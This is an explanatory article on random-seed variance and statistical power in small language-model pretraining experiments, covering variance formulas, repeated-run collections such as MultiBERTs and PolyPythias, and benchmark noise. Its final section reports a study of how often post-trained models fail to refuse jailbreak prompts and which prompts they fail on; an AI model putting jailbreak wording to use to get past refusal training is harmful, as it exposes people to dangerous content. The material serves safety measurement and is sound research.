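# Random-seed variance and statistical power in small language-model pretraining experiments

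## Recipes, runs and seeds: the terms and the statistics

Random-seed variance is the variation among neural networks trained by the same method on the same data but with different random numbers. In language models, much of it can arise during pretraining, the long first phase in which a network learns to predict text. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects a real effect of a given size. In small pretraining experiments, researchers train models of perhaps a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to learn how a change in the training data alters a model's behaviour. The more these models differ by chance, the more of them researchers must train before they can attribute a difference to the data.

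Suppose a lab wants to know whether a model behaves better if its training text contains no stories about treacherous machines. The lab trains one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text without the stories. It then gives both a misalignment test, a list of questions scored by the percentage of answers that express a harmful aim. The first model scores 40 and the second 35. But two models trained on the ordinary text would also have got different scores, and with only one model of each kind, the lab cannot know how different. The five-point drop may come from removing the stories or from random variation between training runs.

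### What a seed sets

Pretraining starts from a network with random parameters. The training program feeds it text in batches and adjusts the parameters so that the network gives a higher probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. At intervals the program saves a copy of all the parameters, called a checkpoint. The final pretraining checkpoint is the base model, which can continue a text but does not yet act as an assistant. Post-training teaches it to do so. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used a typical sequence: supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers (including refusals of harmful requests), and then direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of answers with one marked as better.

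A recipe is everything the experimenters fix by design: the data mix, the architecture, the token budget, and hyperparameters such as the learning rate. A run is one complete execution of a recipe and yields one base model. Chang and colleagues took their base models from DataDecide, a public collection with three runs of 100 billion tokens for each of 25 recipes. An experiment that compares recipes has two or more arms, such as one trained on ordinary text and one trained on filtered text.

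Computers generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. The pretraining seed sets the initialization (the random starting parameters), the data order (the sequence and grouping in which documents reach the model), or both. In DataDecide one number sets both, so two runs with different seeds differ in both. The post-training seed controls randomness in the later stage, and in the experiments of Chang and colleagues it sets only the order of the training examples. Other methods have more sources of randomness, including dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, and the random alteration of training examples (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021, *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*).

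Two runs with the same seed can diverge. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order each time, and because they round as they go, the order affects the last digits of the sum. The unit of randomness below is therefore the run, not the seed. Changing the seed is the usual way to get a new run, but not the only one.

### The artifact and the procedure

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an artifact from a procedure, a distinction central to this subject. An artifact is one particular trained model, which is what experimenters test. The procedure is what produced it, including the architecture, the training data, the initialization scheme and the loss function (the quantity that training reduces). Thousands of papers had studied BERT, a Google language model, mostly through a few published checkpoints. Sellam and colleagues trained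 25 new copies of it so that others could study the procedure.

The lab's two scores describe artifacts, and may describe them well. If the lab only has to choose which of its two models to release, it can pick the one that scored 35 and ignore seeds. But the claim that removing the stories makes models safer is about procedures, and it is supposed to hold for the next model that somebody trains on filtered text.

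Sellam and colleagues describe a similar puzzle. A researcher measures gender bias in a single BERT checkpoint and gets 0.35. She applies a bias-reducing method to that checkpoint and gets 0.25. Hoping for a larger reduction, she trains a new model with the method in place from the beginning and gets 0.30. With only one checkpoint of each kind, she can't tell whether the method works less well from scratch, or whether the new run would have scored well above 0.35 without it and the method reduced bias more than before.

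Bouthillier and colleagues recommend treating a benchmark score as one realization of a random variable. Sellam and colleagues write θ for a recipe's average score over all possible seeds. The effect of a change in data is the difference between two such averages. Nobody can observe θ, but it can be estimated from several runs.

### Five runs in numbers

Suppose the lab pretrains five base models with its ordinary recipe, each with a different seed, then post-trains each one once, again with a different seed for each. To set other noise aside for now, assume the test is long enough that each model's score is practically exact. The invented scores are 46, 38, 36, 38 and 42.

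The mean is 40. The scores differ from it by +6, −2, −4, −2 and +2, and the squares of these differences add up to 64. Dividing that sum by four gives a variance of 16. The divisor is one less than the number of runs because the mean was computed from the same five scores. The square root of the variance, 4 points, is the run-to-run standard deviation, the typical distance of one run's score from the recipe's average. With a single run the divisor would be zero, so training one model per arm gives no estimate of the standard deviation.

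The standard error measures how far the mean of the five runs typically lies from the recipe's true average. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 4/√5, or about 1.8 points. More runs reduce the standard error but leave the standard deviation roughly unchanged. Readers who confuse the two will misjudge the noise, here by a factor of more than two. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces a checklist under which authors should state whether their error bars show the standard deviation or the standard error, and which sources of variability the bars capture.

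A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that, over many repetitions of the experiment, would contain the true average 95% of the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which suits an average over hundreds of questions. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the true standard deviation, so the multiplier has to be larger. Student's t distribution, the usual correction for small samples, gives a multiplier of 2.78 and an interval of 35 to 45.

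The five runs make ten pairs, and in four of them the scores differ by five points or more, though every model came from the same recipe. If a lab attributes every gap of five points or more between two single runs to the data, it will be wrong about four times in ten when the data have no effect. This mistake is called a false positive, or Type I error, and researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of it. The difference between two single runs has a variance of 16 + 16 = 32, and so a standard deviation of 5.7 points. Keeping the false positive rate at 5% therefore requires a gap of about 11 points.

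That strictness makes real effects easier to miss. Power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size. Suppose that removing the stories lowers the recipe's average by five points. If scores follow a bell curve and the lab knows the standard deviation exactly, an experiment with one run per arm needs a gap of about 11 points for significance, and it will show one that large about 14% of the time. With five runs per arm, the required gap falls to about 5 points and power rises to about one half. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, note that researchers often call an experiment underpowered if its power is below 80%. They recommend estimating power by simulation, which means assuming an effect and a spread, generating thousands of simulated experiments, and counting the share that come out significant in the right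 direction.

Besides missing real effects, a low-powered experiment tends to exaggerate the ones it detects. With one run per arm, a gap is significant only if it exceeds 11 points, which is more than twice the true effect, so every significant finding overstates the effect's size. About one in sixty significant findings would also have the wrong sign. Card and colleagues call these Type M (magnitude) and Type S (sign) errors, and they warn that a significant result is not evidence that the experiment had high power.

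### Questions, answers and runs

Real tests have few enough questions to add noise of their own, and papers often report one kind of noise as if it were all of it. Miller treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool that its authors might have written. A different sample would have been a little harder or easier for the same model, and this variation is question noise. Answer noise arises because a language model usually picks each token at random according to its computed probabilities, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. Both authors separate them with the law of total variance, under which the variance of a score equals the variance of the questions' expected scores plus the average variance of the answers' scores around those expected scores.

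Asking more questions reduces both the noise from the choice of questions and the noise in the answers. Sampling several answers to each question reduces only the answer noise. In an idealized case that Miller works through, with difficulty spread evenly from impossible to trivial, a second answer per question cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Rewording the questions helps less than it may appear to, because a model tends to get ten wordings of one question all right or all wrong. In the extreme case where the results always agree, Miller's correction for such clusters counts the ten wordings as a single question.

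None of this accounts for variation from the training run. Miller's formulas treat the model as fixed and have no term for that variation. Wang lists training seeds as a possible source of prediction noise, but adds in an appendix that the usual averaging argument fails for them. That argument requires chance to act on each question separately, as it does when answers are sampled, whereas a training run affects all the answers at once.

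The arithmetic is short. Let v be the variance, from run to run, of a model's expected score on one question, and let c be the average covariance between two questions, meaning the extent to which a run that does well on one also does well on the other. The variance over runs of an average over N questions is then

v/N + (1 − 1/N) × c

As N grows, v/N goes to zero, leaving c. If runs shifted each question independently, c would be zero and a long enough test would remove the problem. If some runs are generally more misaligned than others, c is positive and equals the square of the run-to-run standard deviation that the five long tests measured. In Miller's terms, all of one model's answers form one cluster, so an experiment with one model per arm has one cluster per arm, however many answers it contains.

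### The variance of one score

The parts fit into one formula. Take a model that answers N questions K times each, and let S be its score. Then

Var(S) = B + P + Q/N + A/(N × K)

B, P, Q and A are variance components. B is the variance between base models of the same recipe, and P is the variance that the post-training seed adds among assistants built on one base model. Q is the variance of expected scores between questions, and A is the average variance between repeated answers to one question. N and K appear only in the denominators under Q and A.

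For the invented recipe, B + P is 16, the square of the four-point standard deviation. Let Q be 800 and A be 1,600, in squared percentage points. Their sum, 2,400, is the variance of a single yes-or-no answer when 40% of answers are misaligned. The last row of the table is an average over five models, assuming that all five answer the same questions and that the same questions are hard for each of them.

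| Runs | Questions | Answers per question | Training part | Question part | Answer part | Total variance | Standard deviation of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 28 | 5.3 points |
| 1 | 200 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 0.4 | 20.4 | 4.5 points |
| 1 | 2,000 | 20 | 16 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 16.4 | 4.1 points |
| 5 | 200 | 1 | 3.2 | 4 | 1.6 | 8.8 | 3.0 points |

Forty thousand answers from one model leave more uncertainty about the recipe than one thousand answers from five models. In the last row, the question part is still 4, because more runs on the same 200 questions do not make the questions more representative. For this reason, Wang objects to studies that use the spread between repeated runs on a fixed test as their whole error bar. Sellam and colleagues prove the same split for large samples, with one part of the error in an estimate of θ coming from the finite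 test and the other from the finite number of seeds.

If all the models answer the same questions, a comparison between two arms can remove much of the question part, because shared difficulty cancels in the difference. Miller recommends this paired analysis, which requires no extra data. However, it also makes it easier to confuse the artifact with the procedure. With 2,000 shared questions, the lab might show beyond reasonable doubt that its second model is less misaligned than its first, but the training parts of the two arms, 16 and 16, would still count in full toward the uncertainty of any claim about the recipes. The same caution applies to bootstrap intervals, which are computed by redrawing the observed data at random many times and recalculating the result. If only the questions are redrawn, the interval reflects only variation between questions. Chang and colleagues say that their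 own bootstrap intervals over prompts describe how far a number would move with other prompts, not with other base models.

The components in the formula sum exactly to the total variance because each is an average over the sources that come after it in this order: base models, post-training seeds within a base model, questions, answers. Variances measured in another way need not add up. Bouthillier and colleagues varied one source at a time while holding the others fixed, and they caution that the resulting figures are not independent and do not sum to the total. So B may differ from the variance due to initialization plus the variance due to data order if the effect of an initialization depends on the order of the documents.

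## How far identical recipes differ on loss and capability benchmarks

Measuring a recipe's run-to-run standard deviation directly requires running the whole recipe several times, which few groups can afford. One rerun of a one-billion-parameter (1B) model took Chang and colleagues about 745 H200 GPU-hours. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7B models, each of which took about 15,000 GPU-hours on older A100s. Most of what researchers know about the variation between language models trained with the same recipe comes from these ten runs and three other collections of runs.

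### The repeated runs

MultiBERTs, released in 2021, is the oldest of the four collections. Its models learn to fill in words hidden in a text, whereas those in the other collections predict the next token. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 copies of BERT-Base, which has about 110 million parameters, on books and Wikipedia for two million steps each, using a different initialization and data order for each copy. BERT needs further training before it can be tested on benchmarks, so they fine-tuned each copy on eight of the nine tasks in GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark that includes judging whether two questions have the same meaning, and on SQuAD, where the model finds the answer to a question in a passage. They repeated the GLUE fine-tuning five times per copy and averaged the scores, so the remaining variation comes mostly from pretraining.

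Sellam and colleagues then compared Google's original BERT checkpoint with the 25 copies. On most tasks it scored between the worst copy and the best, but it beat all 25 on the duplicate-question task and scored below all of them on both versions of SQuAD. If the original were a 26th run of the same procedure, it would fall outside the range of the others on about one task in 13. Among ten tasks (eight from GLUE and the two SQuAD versions), one such result would not be surprising, but three are more than chance would usually produce. The researchers consider chance and small differences in training as possible explanations, since the exact corpus behind the original is not available.

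*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the public Pythia suite of next-token models with nine new runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten per size. Each run used 300 billion tokens of English text, and each seed changed both the initialization and the data order. An earlier set of ten GPT-2 runs covered only two sizes.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tests how well small experiments predict the best training data for larger models. The team trained 25 recipes at 14 sizes with three seeds each, 1,050 models in all. The recipes include well-known web corpora, mixtures of them, and versions with stricter quality filters. The team trained all three runs to the end only at 1B parameters, and stopped the second and third runs early at other sizes.

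Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7B models that differed only in initialization and tested 21 checkpoints of each on 13 benchmarks. All ten models were trained on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, so the figures exclude any variation due to data order.

### Loss and averages over benchmarks

Scores differ least between runs when they average over a lot of text or many benchmarks. Chang and colleagues used the same code to score all 75 of DataDecide's 1B base models, three for each of 25 recipes. Three runs are too few to estimate one recipe's standard deviation well. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval extends from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. Chang and colleagues therefore averaged the 25 variances and took the square root. This assumes that all recipes are about equally noisy, but it narrows the interval to between 16% below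 the estimate and 24% above it.

The pooled standard deviation of held-out loss is 0.0125 nats. Held-out loss measures how well a model predicts text outside its training data. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the natural logarithm makes the unit a nat. Chang and colleagues averaged it over eleven sets of text. For DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web corpus and the recipe they studied most closely, the mean loss was 2.6551, which corresponds to a typical probability of 7.0% for the correct token. That probability would be 7.1% in a run one standard deviation better and 6.9% in a run one standard deviation worse.

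The average accuracy over DataDecide's ten benchmarks has a pooled standard deviation of 0.58 percentage points, and DCLM-Baseline's mean is 57.9%. Chang and colleagues later trained four more models on this corpus to find out where the variation comes from. These scored between 56.8% and 58.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.57 points. Their losses ranged from 2.648 to 2.654, a narrower spread than the pooled standard deviation for loss would suggest. Loss may vary less between runs of DCLM-Baseline than between runs of most recipes, though four runs are too few to be sure.

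Averaging over benchmarks removes less noise when runs that do badly on one benchmark tend to do badly on others. If ten equally noisy benchmarks varied independently, their average would have about a third of the standard deviation of one. The PolyPythias runs suggest a smaller reduction. Van der Wal and colleagues rescaled the accuracies of the ten runs at each model size so that each of four tasks had a standard deviation of one, then averaged the tasks. The variance of this average would be 0.25 if the tasks were independent, but it was between 0.58 and 0.84 at the four smaller sizes. Some runs are generally better than others, and averaging over more benchmarks of the same kind will not remove that difference.

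### Single benchmarks

The spread is larger on single benchmarks. Magnusson and colleagues report that the standard deviation between 1B runs can reach 2 points of accuracy for some recipes on most tasks. That figure is a maximum, and estimates from three runs are noisy. Even if all 25 recipes had the same true standard deviation, the largest of the 25 estimates would be about twice the true value, so the typical standard deviation on one benchmark is probably nearer 1 point.

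For each benchmark, the run-to-run column below gives the standard deviation across Madaan and colleagues' ten 7B models, averaged over the 21 checkpoints. The last column gives the standard error due to the limited number of questions, which is their 95% interval for a single model divided by 1.96.

| Benchmark | Questions | Final score (%) | Run-to-run standard deviation (points) | Standard error from the questions (points) |
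|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| MMLU, cloze format | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 4.1 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 76.9 | 0.41 | 1.02 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 42.7 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| SIQA | 1,954 | 46.7 | 0.55 | 1.13 |
| MMLU, letter format | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 16.4 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
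| AGIEval | 2,546 | 23.4 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 29.1 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| COPA | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 4.23 |

The two shortest tests, COPA and HumanEval, are also the noisiest. COPA asks for the cause or effect of an event, and HumanEval is a set of programming problems. HellaSwag is much longer and less noisy, with more than ten thousand questions that each ask the model to pick the most plausible of four continuations of a scene. The standard deviations for the final checkpoints alone are mostly similar, but they differ on short tests. HumanEval's rises from 1.11 to 1.75.

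Madaan and colleagues observe that the run-to-run figures are generally well below the 95% intervals. They suggest that a lab comparing two data mixes should use the run-to-run figure, which is closer to what the comparison needs. The reasoning is sound, because the difficulty of the shared questions cancels in a paired comparison. But a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so comparing it with one standard deviation across runs makes the run-to-run variation look too small. On a common scale, as in the table, the run-to-run figure is larger on five of the fourteen tests.

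In four of those five, the model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list. The clearest case is BIG-Bench Hard, a mix of difficult reasoning tasks. If the ten models differed only by independent luck on each question, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.55 points, but the measured figure is 0.87. So a run's results on different questions must be somewhat correlated, which is the covariance c from the earlier arithmetic. Here it contributes a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 points, which a longer test would not remove.

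### Tests that the models cannot do

A benchmark can also have a small standard deviation because the models haven't learned the task. A model that can't do a four-option test scores about 25% whatever its seed or data, and one that can't solve mathematics problems scores about zero. Researchers call this the floor effect. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 7B models average 1.5% with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, one of the smallest in the table. No run can fall more than 1.5 points below that average, so the standard deviation doesn't show how far apart the runs would be if they had learned to solve the problems. The standard deviation is 15% of the average score on MATH, against 0.3% on HellaSwag.

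Scores on multiple-choice tests vary between runs even when models are only guessing. On MMLU, an exam with 14,042 four-option questions across many school and university subjects, guessing alone gives a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 14,042), or 0.37 points. In the usual format, where the prompt lists the options and the model has to give the highest probability to the right letter, the ten models scored 25.9% even at the end of training, with a standard deviation of 0.57 points.

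Madaan and colleagues gave the same models the same questions in the cloze format, in which the prompt lists no options and the experimenter compares the probabilities of the four answer texts. The score rose to 37.5% and the standard deviation fell to 0.22. A likely reason is that runs which have learned the same facts get the same questions right, so luck affects their scores less. But a 13B model trained for longer improved suddenly on the letter format at around 800 billion tokens and afterwards scored higher with letters than without. Madaan and colleagues recommend the cloze format for pretraining comparisons because its scores are less noisy early in training and still seem to predict final performance in the letter format.

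Small models often score no better than chance. In the PolyPythias suite, models of every size score at chance on four of the eight tasks: ARC Challenge, LogiQA, WSC and WinoGrande. Of DataDecide's ten benchmarks, only BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) stays at a trivial score, so small experiments on it predict almost nothing about which data is better.

Madaan and colleagues also suggest replacing accuracy, which counts each answer as right or wrong, with the probability that the model assigns to an answer. They judge a metric by the ratio of its mean to its standard deviation across runs, and this change raises the ratio from 46 to 382 on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. But a high ratio need not help in comparing recipes, because a metric's mean can be large even when the difference between recipes is zero. The ratio for probabilities is 348 in the letter format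 of MMLU, where the models were guessing. Magnusson and colleagues make the more relevant comparison, between the variation across recipes and the variation across runs of one recipe. They find that small experiments rank recipes better on benchmarks where the first is large and the second is small. They also find that, at small scales, probabilities predict which data will do better at least as well as accuracy does, which is better support for the suggestion.

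### The standard deviations together

| Runs | Model size | Tokens per run | Runs per recipe | What the seed changed | Measure | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellam and colleagues | 110M | 262 billion | 25 | Initialization and order | Accuracy on Winogender, a pronoun test | 1.2 points (given as 62.6 ± 1.2%) |
| van der Wal and colleagues | 14M to 410M | 300 billion | 10 at each size | Initialization and order | Accuracy on eight tasks | Shown in plots |
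| Chang and colleagues, on DataDecide's runs | 1B | 100 billion | 3, for 25 recipes | Initialization and order | Held-out loss | 0.0125 nats |
| Chang and colleagues, on DataDecide's runs | 1B | 100 billion | 3, for 25 recipes | Initialization and order | Average of ten benchmarks | 0.58 points |
| Magnusson and colleagues | 1B | 100 billion | 3, for 25 recipes | Initialization and order | Single benchmarks | Up to 2 points |
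| Madaan and colleagues | 7B | 210 billion | 10 | Initialization only | Single benchmarks | 0.21 to 2.15 points |

BERT's token count is the number of steps times the batch size times the sequence length, and it includes many passes over the same corpus. Sellam and colleagues plot the GLUE and SQuAD scores instead of listing standard deviations, so the table gives their accuracy on Winogender, which tests whether a system can work out whom a pronoun refers to.

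The table is not good evidence that large models vary less than small ones, because the 7B and 1B runs also differ in data, in what the seed changed, and in the length and format of the tests. No collection repeats one recipe at both sizes. Madaan and colleagues found that the spread between their runs stayed roughly constant as scores improved during training, which they take as a sign that the figures may hold for models trained for longer.

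### Single answers

Two models can get the same score with different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers with those of the seed-0 run of the same size, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts the matches two models would produce by chance. Let p_o be the share of questions on which the two models give the same answer, and p_e the share on which they would agree if each kept its overall preferences for the options but chose independently of the other. Then

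κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 when two models give identical answers and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. The PolyPythias runs end at about 0.5, which van der Wal and colleagues describe as moderate agreement. On a test with four options, all chosen equally often, chance agreement (p_e) is 0.25, so a kappa of 0.5 means that the two models agree on 62.5% of the questions.

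Agreement between runs peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 of 143,000, possibly because all the runs begin by choosing the same wrong default answer. By step 10,000 it had dropped to 0.5, and it stayed there. Meanwhile, each run agreed more and more with its own final checkpoint, so the runs were settling on different sets of answers.

The scores stay close because most of these differences cancel. Suppose two runs take a test of 1,000 questions, and on 200 of them exactly one run is right. If each of the 200 is equally likely to favour either run, the gap between the scores will typically be √200, or about 14 questions, which is 1.4 percentage points. On a test of 10,000 questions with 2,000 such cases, the typical gap is about 45 questions, or 0.45 points. The runs disagree on the same share of questions in both tests, but the gap between their scores is about a third as large on the longer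 one. This cancellation helps a researcher who only needs the score, but not one who wants to know which facts a model has learned or which harmful requests it will refuse.

### Runs that go wrong

Most of these runs fit a bell curve well enough, but not all do. Van der Wal and colleagues checked for outliers on the four tasks where all their models beat chance, flagging any run more than two standard deviations from the mean for its size. They found two among the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters. These were also the only runs whose training loss had sudden upward spikes. If outliers occurred at random, both would be the same size about one time in five, so finding both at the largest size is only weak evidence that larger models are more prone to them.

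A statistical model of the network's parameters separates the same two outliers from the normal runs. It sorts each run's checkpoints into five states according to quantities such as the average magnitude of the parameters. Normal runs pass through the states in order, while the two outliers skip a state and fall back to an earlier one long before their benchmark scores get worse. This is of limited use as an early warning so far, because Van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final performance reliably.

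Seed 4 is a much worse outlier than seed 3. In the regression that links the sequence of states to average standardized accuracy, seed 4 has a value of −2.80 standard deviations, seed 3 has −0.57, and the other eight seeds lie between +0.29 and +0.49. With ten runs, no score can be further than about three standard deviations from the mean, because an extreme run inflates the standard deviation. If these values are close to the actual scores, as the fit (R² of 0.99) suggests, dropping seed 4 would cut the group's standard deviation by about two thirds.

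Three runs drawn at random from the ten would include neither outlier 47% of the time, and a lab with only those three would conclude that the recipe varies far less across seeds than it does. A lab whose only run was seed 4 would probably attribute the result to its data.

### What "largely stable" covers

Van der Wal and colleagues conclude from three kinds of measurement that language modelling is "largely stable", with some exceptions. Benchmark accuracy was consistent across seeds at every size except for the two outliers, and it improved predictably with model size on the tasks that the models could do. The team also trained small classifiers to detect linguistic information inside the networks, such as parts of speech or sentiment. This information developed along similar paths in different runs, and the curves for different model sizes correlate at 0.94 to 0.99. Finally, all runs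 but two went through the same sequence of training states. The conclusion is fair for research on how models of different sizes learn, where one run per size will usually show the right picture.

PolyPythias does not find the same similarity between seeds on individual answers, where agreement has a kappa of 0.5, or on gender bias tests, where variance was large. It suggests that the tests themselves may be the cause of that variance. Its accuracy plots show the median and the middle half of the ten runs, so two unusually low runs would not change the plotted range. The largest model in the suite has 410 million parameters.

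Stability also depends on the size of the differences being compared. The largest PolyPythias model has 29 times as many parameters as the smallest, and chance variation between runs is small compared with the effect of that size difference. Two data mixes may differ by much less. Chang and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.58 points for the ten-benchmark average, which gives the gap between two single runs a standard deviation of 0.82 points. If one mix is truly better by half a point, the worse mix will score higher in about 27% of comparisons that use one run of each.

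## How far identical recipes differ on safety metrics

Safety scores can vary far more between runs than accuracy does, even when both come from the same test. Sellam and colleagues evaluated their 25 BERT runs on the Winogender pronoun test. Accuracy was 62.6 ± 1.2%, but a gender-bias score on the same sentences ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7.

Winogender has 720 sentences about 60 occupations, with male, female or neutral pronouns. Sellam and colleagues scored how far the system's choices favour one gender for each occupation, then correlated the 60 scores with official US statistics on each occupation's gender balance. A correlation of 0 means the system's preferences have no linear relation to the labour market, and 1 means a perfect linear relation. The average over the 25 checkpoints was 0.42. If 25 values from a bell curve span 0.6, their standard deviation is typically about 0.15, more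 than a third of that average. A researcher with only one of the checkpoints could have reported either a weak or a strong stereotype.

Accuracy counts all errors equally, but the bias score depends on which occupations the errors involve, and it is computed from only 60 data points. After pretraining, the team also trained a small pronoun classifier on top of each copy five times, with different seeds. They attribute some of the variation in the bias score to this step but still find a "large intrinsic contribution" from the pretraining seed.

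Van der Wal and colleagues found large variance between seeds on two gender-bias tests. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model prefers the stereotypical version of a sentence, and a simpler test measures how often it prefers male words to female ones. At every model size, the runs shifted suddenly towards male words between steps 100 and 1,000, as they learned grammatical gender agreement. The team attributes the later spread between seeds to small benchmarks and poor test items, but they did not test this explanation, and they show the spread only in plots.

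Every run answered the same items, so bad items can create differences between runs only if each run's answers to them are close to arbitrary. In the earlier formula, such noise would be part of v/N, and real differences in bias would be part of c. Splitting a test in half would help to distinguish noise from real differences, because real differences would put the same runs on top in both halves.

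### 150 models from 25 recipes

Chang and colleagues measured refusal of harmful requests in a preprint of October 2026. They gave each of DataDecide's 75 base models of 1B parameters the same post-training twice with different seeds, producing 150 assistants. The supervised fine-tuning used 866,138 examples, including 110,800 from safety datasets, and the preference training used 378,301 pairs of answers.

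The main test has 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which combine a harmful request with wording meant to get past a model's refusal training. Of these, 2,000 come from the WildJailbreak collection and 1,212 from HarmBench. The team also used 1,240 plain harmful requests and 1,774 harmless prompts that an assistant should not refuse. Each assistant answered every prompt 20 times. A rule-based check removed incoherent answers, and a classifier called WildGuard labelled each remaining answer as a refusal or not. An assistant's non-refusal rate on a prompt is the share of these remaining answers that are not refusals.

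Chang and colleagues ask whether two models fail on the same prompts and whether they fail equally often.

### Correcting a correlation for sampling noise

To compare two models prompt by prompt, the team computes the Pearson correlation r between their non-refusal rates on 3,212 prompts. Each rate is estimated from only 20 answers, so r falls below 1 even for two identical models. How far below depends on the noise in each model's rates, which the team measures by comparing a model with itself.

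For each model, they compute one list of rates from the odd-numbered answers and another from the even-numbered ones, and correlate the two. Call this correlation h. Each half has only ten answers per prompt and is noisier than the full list, so a standard formula converts h to the value expected with all 20:

ρ = 2h / (1 + h)

The result, ρ, is the model's reliability. The corrected correlation between models a and b is then

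r / √(ρ_a × ρ_b)

For assistants built on DCLM-Baseline, h is typically about 0.90 and ρ about 0.945. Two assistants from the same base model have a raw correlation of 0.930, or 0.984 after dividing by ρ. Two assistants from different runs of the recipe have a raw correlation of 0.767, or 0.81 after the same correction.

To check this method, the team post-trained twelve of the models a second time with the same seeds, changing only how the work was divided among the GPUs. The two versions of each model had a raw correlation of 0.945 on average and a corrected correlation of 0.9999. The correction therefore brings the correlation to about 1 when two models behave alike, so the gap between 0.984 and 1 is a real effect of the post-training seed.

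### Which prompts fail

The table gives the results for all 150 models. The fourth column gives the share of prompts that the other model also fails to refuse at least nine times in ten, among those that one model fails to refuse that often. The last column covers only the HarmBench prompts, for which the team could estimate and subtract the difficulty of each request and each type of wording for a given model.

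| What the two models share | Pairs | Corrected correlation | Same prompts fail at least 9 times in 10 | Correlation after subtracting difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 75 | 0.984 | 75.0% | 0.946 |
| Recipe, but not base model | 300 | 0.811 | 60.9% | 0.421 |
| Neither | 10,800 | 0.779 | 58.7% | 0.365 |

A new pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the recipe as well lowers it by only another 0.032. Before running the experiment, Chang and colleagues had expected the recipe to matter at least as much as the run. The order in the table holds for each of the 25 recipes, and every pair of models from different runs of the same recipe agreed less closely than every pair built on the same base model.

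Much of the 0.811 correlation comes from prompts that are easy or hard for every model. Most models refuse the plainest requests and fail on the strongest jailbreaks, however they were trained. With those shared effects subtracted, the correlation between two runs of a recipe drops to 0.421, while the correlation between two assistants from one base model is still 0.946. The 75% in the table also understates how similar assistants from one base model are, because with 20 answers per prompt, a rate near 90% can land on either side of the threshold by chance. Among 240,825 combinations of such pairs and prompts, the team found only one where one model failed at least nine times in ten and the other at most once in ten. Between different runs of one recipe, this happened on about two prompts in a thousand.

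The pattern is specific enough to identify a pretraining run. The team compared each of the 75 assistants trained with the second post-training seed to all 75 trained with the first, and the closest match always came from the same base model. With only 50 random prompts, this held 98% of the time. Matching an assistant to its recipe was much harder when the reference had no model from the same run, and succeeded for 24 of 50 assistants. The seed number does not explain the agreement, since models retrained from the same pretraining seed matched the original only slightly better than other runs of the recipe did.

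Data can matter more than the averages suggest. For example, one recipe keeps only the 3% of DCLM-Baseline documents that a classifier ranks highest for educational quality, and its models correlate with those of other recipes at only 0.647. Most of the 25 recipes are broad web corpora, mixtures of them, or milder filters, and this similarity may partly explain why the recipe has a small average effect. An experiment that removed a whole category of text could find a larger effect.

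### Checks on the agreement between models

Two assistants from one base model often write nearly identical answers, so a classifier that mislabels one may mislabel the other in the same way and inflate their correlation. To check for this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand without seeing the classifier's labels. By their labels, the raw correlation was 0.635 for models sharing a base model and 0.479 for models sharing only a recipe. The difference was 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294), compared with 0.203 by the classifier's labels on the same answers. The classifier therefore did not create the effect, but four models are too few to rule out that it exaggerated the effect.

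The effect also appears in smaller models. On DCLM-Baseline, the difference between the two kinds of pair is 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. These figures are weak evidence that the effect shrinks as models grow, because the smaller models fail on most jailbreak prompts (the classifier labeled 78% of answers as failures at 150 million parameters). That leaves less room for prompts to differ, which may lower the agreement between their runs.

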